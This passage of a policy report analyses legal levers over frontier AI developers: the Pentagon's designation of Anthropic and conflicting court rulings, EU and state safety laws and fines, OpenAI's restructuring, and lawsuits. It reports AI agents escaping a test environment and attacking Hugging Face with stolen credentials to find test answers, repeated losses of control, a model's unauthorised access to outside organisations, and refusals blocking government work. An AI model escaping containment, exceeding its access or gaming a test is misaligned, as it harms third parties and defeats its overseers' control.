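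On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, and found no reason to believe that a company openly arguing over contract terms would secretly sabotage its software. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government's lawyers relied instead on the risk that a future version might contain hidden flaws.

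The Pentagon had also broken its own rules. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it while negotiating the contract. Hegseth's notices to Congress omitted the required discussion of less intrusive measures. On March 4, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand.

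The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its actions did not matter. CCIA, a technology trade association, opposes the ruling.

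Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security tasks that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court cited occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' work. Lin had given little weight to one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

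Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's reading, she argued, any contractor able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for favouring a dictionary over Congress's own words.

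| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes, and the Pentagon showed none | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Unconstitutionally late | Prompt and fair |
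| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The different wording explains part of the split, since "any person" is broader than "adversary", but not why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, which was the same on March 3 whichever statute Hegseth cited. Henderson's reading of the 2018 law seems stronger. Most software licences restrict what customers may do, so the majority's approach would let the Pentagon treat a great many ordinary suppliers as security risks.

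On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former national security officials from both parties' administrations supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, despite Anthropic's victory in San Francisco.

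### What exclusion costs a developer

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. That was about 0.12% of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate at the end of October, and 0.7% of the $14 billion run rate the company announced in February, shortly before the designation. A threat to cancel the contract could not have done much financial harm.

Losing defence contractors as customers would cost Anthropic far more. The company told the San Francisco court that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50–100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had reason to choose high figures because it was asking for an injunction, but the government did not rebut them.

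A rough calculation gives a similar result. If defence contractors accounted for 5% of Anthropic's sales, a share chosen only for illustration, they would spend about $4 billion a year at October's run rate. Losing between half and all of that would cost Anthropic $2 billion to $4 billion a year, which is 20 to 40 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement but at most 5% of sales.

The loss depends heavily on how much of contractors' work the exclusion covers. The Justice Department told the San Francisco court that the § 3252 designation would still let contractors use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor could even use Claude as a general tool to write software for a Pentagon system. If only a quarter of contractors' spending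 on Claude were for Pentagon work, the loss in the example above would fall to about $1 billion.

Hegseth's social media post went much further, barring military suppliers from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon supplies Anthropic's computing and also sells cloud services to the military, so the ban, taken literally, would have forced it to choose between the two customers. Losing that computing could have threatened Anthropic's survival, while losing a few per cent of sales would not. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order.

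Customers may still avoid Anthropic's products more than the law requires. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the Pentagon. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that gets most of its income from the Pentagon may well drop Anthropic rather than risk losing that business.

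Anthropic's total sales nevertheless grew almost sixfold between February and October. Lin suspended the § 3252 designation and Trump's government-wide ban on March 26, so most of that growth came while the broadest restrictions were on hold. But one Pentagon exclusion, the § 4713 designation, was in force throughout. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend it, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Sales might have grown faster without that exclusion, but their growth shows that a frontier developer can survive losing the Pentagon's business. It is much weaker evidence that one could survive a ban that also covered its cloud suppliers.

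### Using the same lever to tighten safeguards

The Pentagon got Anthropic to give up most of its usage restrictions during ordinary negotiations, when the company stood to lose only a contract. Anthropic would not give up the last two even when Hegseth threatened to exclude it. A government that wanted stronger safeguards could expect a similar response. Developers would probably accept conditions that were easy to meet, such as sharing test results or reporting incidents that affect government users, to keep the business. They would be more likely to refuse conditions that delayed every product or conflicted with something they considered essential.

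The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic partly because OpenAI was ready to replace it. A demand for costly safety practices would be less credible if every leading developer refused, since the government would then have to accept worse models or back down. If one good developer agreed, the others would risk losing the market to it. The government's behaviour after February shows how hard it is to go without a leading model. By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, and White House officials were discussing further collaboration with Anthropic.

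Purchasing conditions would reach further if they applied to the company rather than to the product. Under an ordinary contract term, a developer could carefully test and secure the version it sells to the government while doing neither for the models it sells to everyone else. Congress could instead follow Section 889 and bar agencies from hiring any contractor that uses models from a developer that doesn't meet a safety requirement, such as having the security of its model weights independently checked. The developer would then risk losing contractors' commercial business as well as the government's own. Experience with contractor cybersecurity suggests that outside assessors would have to do the checking.

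The existing supply-chain laws would support demands for better security more readily than demands for testing that protects the public. Weak security at a developer could let a foreign agent tamper with a model before it reached the Pentagon, which is sabotage even on Henderson's narrow reading. The laws would be harder to use against a developer that failed to test whether its public chatbot helps people make biological weapons, because that failure endangers the public rather than a government system.

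The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also discourage safeguards. If a model's refusal to perform a task can count as a supply-chain risk, a developer that adds refusals to a product sold to the Pentagon takes on a legal risk it could avoid by leaving them out. A later administration could use the same discretion to demand more safeguards, and its successor could reverse the demand. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. A developer would have more reason to spend years building a safety practice if a statute required it than if the requirement depended on who was defence secretary.

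Lin's ruling leaves agencies broad freedom to set purchasing conditions, provided they do so properly. She stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She objected to retaliation, the lack of notice and a ban that no statute supported. An agency that published its safety requirements in advance and applied them to every bidder would avoid most of these problems.

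Some federal purchasing rules already require safety practices. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions affecting matters such as people's rights or safety. Civilian agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them and keep people overseeing them. An agency that cannot comply is supposed to stop using the system, which gives it a reason to demand the necessary information from its supplier. National security systems are exempt. Further guidance in December 2025 told agencies to obtain documentation and acceptable-use policies from suppliers of large language models, though mainly to check that the models are truthful and ideologically neutral.

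California requires bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer, and requires its departments to assess the risks before buying. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend new certifications in which AI vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The state and federal rules mostly concern how a model behaves for the agency that uses it. They give a government little influence over how a developer protects its weights or what it does with a model it never sells.

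Purchasing conditions are unlikely to drive a developer abroad. A company that dislikes them can stop selling to the government without moving, and moving would usually make it harder to win back security clearances and defence customers. Anthropic responded to its exclusion by going to court.

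## Safety duties backed by fines in the European Union, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that impose safety duties on frontier developers whether or not they sell anything to a government. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The three laws impose similar duties, but the maximum fine for a large developer is at least 500 times as high in the EU as in either state.

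### Which developers the laws cover

All three laws treat the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough measure of how dangerous it might be. Commission guidelines, summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, define a general-purpose model as one that can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

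The AI Act's safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to qualify. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

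California's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and most of SB 53's duties apply only to a developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's legislature first chose 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs but later switched to California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The revenue test exempts small companies from most duties, as well as any start-up that trains an enormous model with investors' money before it has much revenue, although the start-up must still report incidents. The EU has no revenue test.

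### What developers must do

According to the European Commission, a developer of a systemic-risk model in the EU must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Act states these duties briefly, and a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives the detail. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, send the Commission a risk report on each new model and, in most cases, let outside evaluators test the model. It also agrees to deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights.

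Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that refuses the code is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it meets its duties. Under *Article 101* of the Act, the European Commission must take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

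SB 53 began as a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made those internal assessments public, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

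SB 53 largely lets developers decide what to put in their frameworks. The state can penalise a company for breaking the commitments in its framework, which makes a voluntary policy enforceable. But this also gives companies a reason to make few commitments and word them vaguely, so that they are harder to break.

New York softened its law too. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments she had agreed with the legislature. New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York also requires a large developer to file a statement of its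 identity and ownership with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Large developers share the cost of running the scheme.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties start at | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | As in California |
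| Safety framework | Required by the code, or an equivalent | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Can officials test the model? | Yes | The law gives no such power | The law gives no such power |
| Can officials order a model off the market? | Yes | No | No |

The states define reportable incidents narrowly. California's legislators limited several categories that were once broader to events that cause harm, so the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the categories in New York's law, which include a loss of control that causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this greatly increases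 catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The intruders in July's Hugging Face breach were OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment. Because nobody was physically hurt, OpenAI would probably have to report the breach under the states' definition only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. Under the EU's code, a serious cyberattack is enough to require a report. OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

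### How the EU enforces its rules

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which usually starts by asking for information. A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers do not show whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's ordinary interface or, if necessary, to the source code. A 60-member expert panel can prompt an evaluation by warning the AI Office of a systemic risk.

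The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first negotiate, and it can make a developer's promises binding. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

So far the Commission has used only its power to request information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It asked most of them about copyright. Developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing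 their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became more pointed in the autumn. The Commission was investigating the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk,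 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On September 11 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" those models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, four months after its powers began, the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine. That is not surprising so early, but it means nobody knows how a developer would respond to an order to withdraw a leading model from the EU.

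An exemption may also protect the two companies. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the incidents because they happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

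Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. If a developer now sells a model in the EU, the Commission could reasonably ask how the company contained it during testing. The argument is much weaker for a model the developer has never sold there, and some of the most dangerous experiments may involve such models.

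The AI Office also has few people for this work. Before its powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results itself, and to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market.

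### How the states enforce theirs

Under SB 53, California developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law. According to a California Legislature analysis, a large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement or not following its own framework. The law relies partly on whistleblowers and does not create inspectors. According to ZwillGen, it bars developers from adopting rules that stop covered employees from reporting a public danger. Legislators removed contractors from that protection, although contractors may see many of the same problems.

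In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the incident reports. The office can write detailed rules without waiting for the legislature, a power that SB 53 did not give any California agency. It could use those rules to specify what a good framework contains, which would make it harder for developers to satisfy the law with vague promises. The attorney general can sue developers that fail to report or make false statements, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

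California also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026. The first public figures on incident reports under SB 53 are due in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries.

### The fines for a developer with $50 billion in revenue

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day.

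| | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| California, per violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |

California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to match the EU's maximum fine. That is conceivable only if courts counted each day or each user as a violation, and the law does not say to count them that way.

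Suppose skipping a safety test would let the developer release a new product a week earlier, and the product would bring in 10% of the developer's revenue. Running the test would then cost about $96 million in sales. If the developer cared only about money, the EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion would deter it from skipping the test as long as the chance of being caught and fined was above about 6.4%. California's maximum would not deter it even if the fine were certain. The state laws therefore work mainly through publicity, whistleblowers and the embarrassment of a lawsuit by the attorney general.

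The EU's figure is a ceiling, and the Commission must keep fines proportionate. The ceiling is based on turnover from the preceding financial year, so it can be low relative to the current revenue of a fast-growing company. If the developer had earned $10 billion the year before, the maximum would fall from $1.5 billion to $300 million. Anthropic grew almost sixfold between February and October, so a fine based on its 2025 sales would be small compared with what it earns now.

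The power to recall a model has a similar weakness, because a developer that ignored a recall order would again face a fine of up to 3% of its turnover under Article 101. The article mentions periodic penalty payments, which would keep growing while the developer refused to comply, but sets no rate for them. A company that earned far more than 3% of its turnover from a model in the EU might therefore be tempted to keep selling it. Few would probably do so, because openly defying the Commission would alarm business customers and invite further fines.

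### What developers have changed

The laws have produced more paperwork. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53, which it had supported as a bill. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had voluntary safety frameworks before any of these laws took effect, and companies tend to support rules that resemble what they already do. SB 53 has mainly made it harder for them to abandon those policies quietly. It is difficult to identify a test or security measure that a developer adopted only because of the law.

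Most evidence on compliance in the EU concerns copyright, and it is not encouraging. The duty to publish a summary of training data has applied to new models since August 2025. A year later, many developers had published only cursory summaries or none, according to Euractiv. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had written to developers that had not published a summary or had ignored its informal questions. This duty was one of the easiest to check, because anyone can look for the summary on a company's website. Compliance may well be worse where outsiders cannot check it, although developers have an extra reason to withhold information about training data, since copyright owners could use it to sue them.

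OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents after the summer's incidents, so the prospect of enforcement seems to have some effect. But the AI Office found the documents insufficient, which suggests that the companies gave less than they could have. Their answers to the formal requests will be better evidence, if the Commission ever publishes them.

### Why moving the headquarters gains little

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most of the companies it covers have never been based in the EU, and developers based elsewhere must appoint a representative there. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore and kept selling to customers in Paris would have the same duties as before.

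A developer could escape those duties only by leaving the market. Suppose the developer with $50 billion in revenue earns a fifth of it, $10 billion, in the EU, and a quarter of that is profit. Withdrawing would cost it $2.5 billion a year, while the largest possible fine is $1.5 billion. Leaving would make sense only if complying cost more than the lost profit, for example because the rules delayed its products everywhere. Developers have sometimes threatened to leave the EU or California. This calculation is a reason to doubt such threats when a fine is the only cost at stake.

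The state laws work in a similar way, but their reach is less certain. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it trains and does not mention where the developer is headquartered. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, so it probably applies to a developer that sells to New Yorkers. AI Law Wiki describes SB 53 as more likely than New York's law to apply to conduct outside the state. The US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate activity with no connection to it, and a developer that had moved abroad would probably raise this limit in court.

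Moving could still weaken the rules on models that a developer keeps to itself. The AI Act generally does not count a model as on the market if a company uses it only for internal work that its products do not depend on. SB 53 requires reports on the risks of internal use, but California would find it hard to enforce that duty against a laboratory in Singapore that offered a different model to Californians. Fines are also harder to collect from a company with no offices or bank accounts in the jurisdiction. This is a small problem for a developer with large sales in the EU, because its customers there owe it money and the Commission can threaten its access to them.

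### The federal effort to override state laws

A federal statute could pre-empt, or override, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but an executive order alone cannot. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but those laws remain in force unless a judge or Congress sets them aside.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would, for three years, override state laws on how companies develop AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026); GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly laws of that kind, so they would be among the most affected. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

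In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger bill. It would also override state AI laws, but it would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harm (a duty of care) and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. This argument is weaker for frontier safety than for most AI laws, because California and New York have made their main requirements identical. Davis Polk notes that New York's office can also accept federal standards for incident reports in place of its own. But other states could pass different laws, and the New York office could write rules that California does not have.

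Whether pre-emption would weaken the pressure on developers depends on what replaces the state laws. A power to block unsafe models would be a far stronger lever than a fine worth ten minutes of revenue, if the government was willing to use it. If Congress replaced the state laws with only voluntary reviews, the public would lose the transparency reports and developers could drop their frameworks without penalty.

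Neither draft had become law by early December. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on AI safety before the midterm elections. Democrats then won both chambers, helped by voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Financial Times reporting that Uuk summarises. Any bill the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in early January, within days of the RAISE Act taking effect.

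## Lawsuits, charity law and insurance

State attorneys general can use AI-specific laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but also much older ones. In 2025 California and Delaware used charity law to get OpenAI to agree to safety conditions, and in November 2026 California sued the company under consumer protection and nuisance law.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and in 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of that subsidiary.

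The directors of a charity hold its assets for the public, but members of the public usually cannot sue if the directors give those assets away. The state attorney general acts for them. In OpenAI's case the beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware had authority because OpenAI was incorporated there. California had authority under a law that also covers out-of-state nonprofits doing business or holding assets in California, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

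OpenAI needed both attorneys general not to object, since either could have sued to stop the deal. A long lawsuit would have been costly because some investors had made their money conditional on the restructuring. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a legal form Anthropic also uses. The nonprofit's stake in the company was worth $130 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In October 2025 the two attorneys general let the deal go ahead on conditions.

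| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up |
| On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore profit | The agreement does not define a safety issue |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow | The committee belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit board |
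| The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board | Only one other nonprofit director has to stay off it |
| Both headquarters stay in California | Subject to the mission and the directors' duties under Delaware law |

The last condition requires OpenAI, which had reportedly considered leaving the state, to give Attorney General Rob Bonta 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to moving either headquarters. OpenAI does not need his permission, so if the directors decided that moving would serve the mission, he would have three weeks to find a reason to stop them. This is weaker than "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California", which is how Bonta described the condition in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

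Bonta can enforce the agreement in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it alone. Senior company staff must meet with his office every quarter, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review a proposed move or change of control. The agreement sets no fine, so if OpenAI broke a promise, he would have to ask a judge to order it to comply. His bargaining position was strongest before the deal closed, because blocking the restructuring in 2025 would have been far easier than getting a judge to undo it now that investors have relied on it to put in billions of dollars.

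CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the agreement had many gaps. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit it, citing evidence about OpenAI's governance from the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)).

A government could not use this lever on most other frontier developers. Anthropic and Google did not begin as charities, so they have no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect.

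### The attack on Hugging Face

The safety committee's remit covers both the development and the release of models. Nine months after the agreement, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked another company.

OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, without the safeguards it puts on its public products. The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) used a shared message board, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). They got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face's logs recorded about 17,600 hostile actions between July 9 and July 13, and the company thinks the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that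 the agents were looking for the answers to their test. They accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The California Attorney General's Office argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs. The office alleges that in May and June, OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public code library, and made about 17,000 edits to a wiki.

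A coalition of attorneys general from 15 states wrote to OpenAI in August demanding an explanation, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena later that month. Bonta announced an investigation in September. He sued on November 16 after OpenAI, by his account, answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

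Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. He also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. He also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the nonprofit and the company.

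The consumer protection claim looks stronger, because much of it depends on OpenAI's own promises. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI never built the continuous monitoring its safety framework called for. If Bonta can show that, he can avoid much of the argument over what a safe AI laboratory looks like. As with SB 53, relying on promises rewards companies that make fewer of them. The nuisance claim does not depend on promises, but it is more novel. California courts have held makers of lead paint liable for a public nuisance in people's homes, but unsafe software experiments are very different from lead paint.

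OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This objection is a poor answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, but it is a fair criticism of lawsuits as policy, since an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. Pusateri also said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. On November 22 Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

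Private groups have gone to court too. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The suit also relies on a California statute, in force since January, that stops a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In November, a coalition of consumer and online safety groups asked a court to halt further development at five AI companies (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

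### Court orders and money

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Damages are money paid for harm already done. The injunction is the important part of Bonta's suit because the penalties could be very small. If the judge counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If the judge instead counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, the total would be $88 million, or about 15 hours of revenue. The total could be far higher if the judge counted every person who saw a misleading statement.

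For example, a judge could order OpenAI to run dangerous tests only on computers with no internet connection, and appoint an outside monitor to check. Such an order could cover tests of unreleased models, which export controls and purchasing rules barely affect. It would come quickly only if OpenAI settled or the judge granted a temporary order before trial. Judges also know much less about containing AI than OpenAI's engineers do. OpenAI could not end the case by leaving California, because the case concerns what the company has already done.

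OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and resumed on October 1, according to the complaint. The pause began after Bonta announced his investigation but before he served the September 30 subpoena, so it is weak evidence that legal pressure changed anything.

Other states are seeking damages as well as court orders. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1 over harm to ChatGPT users, asking for damages, an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Its claims include negligence and strict liability (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). By the time California sued, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users.

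### How liability encourages care

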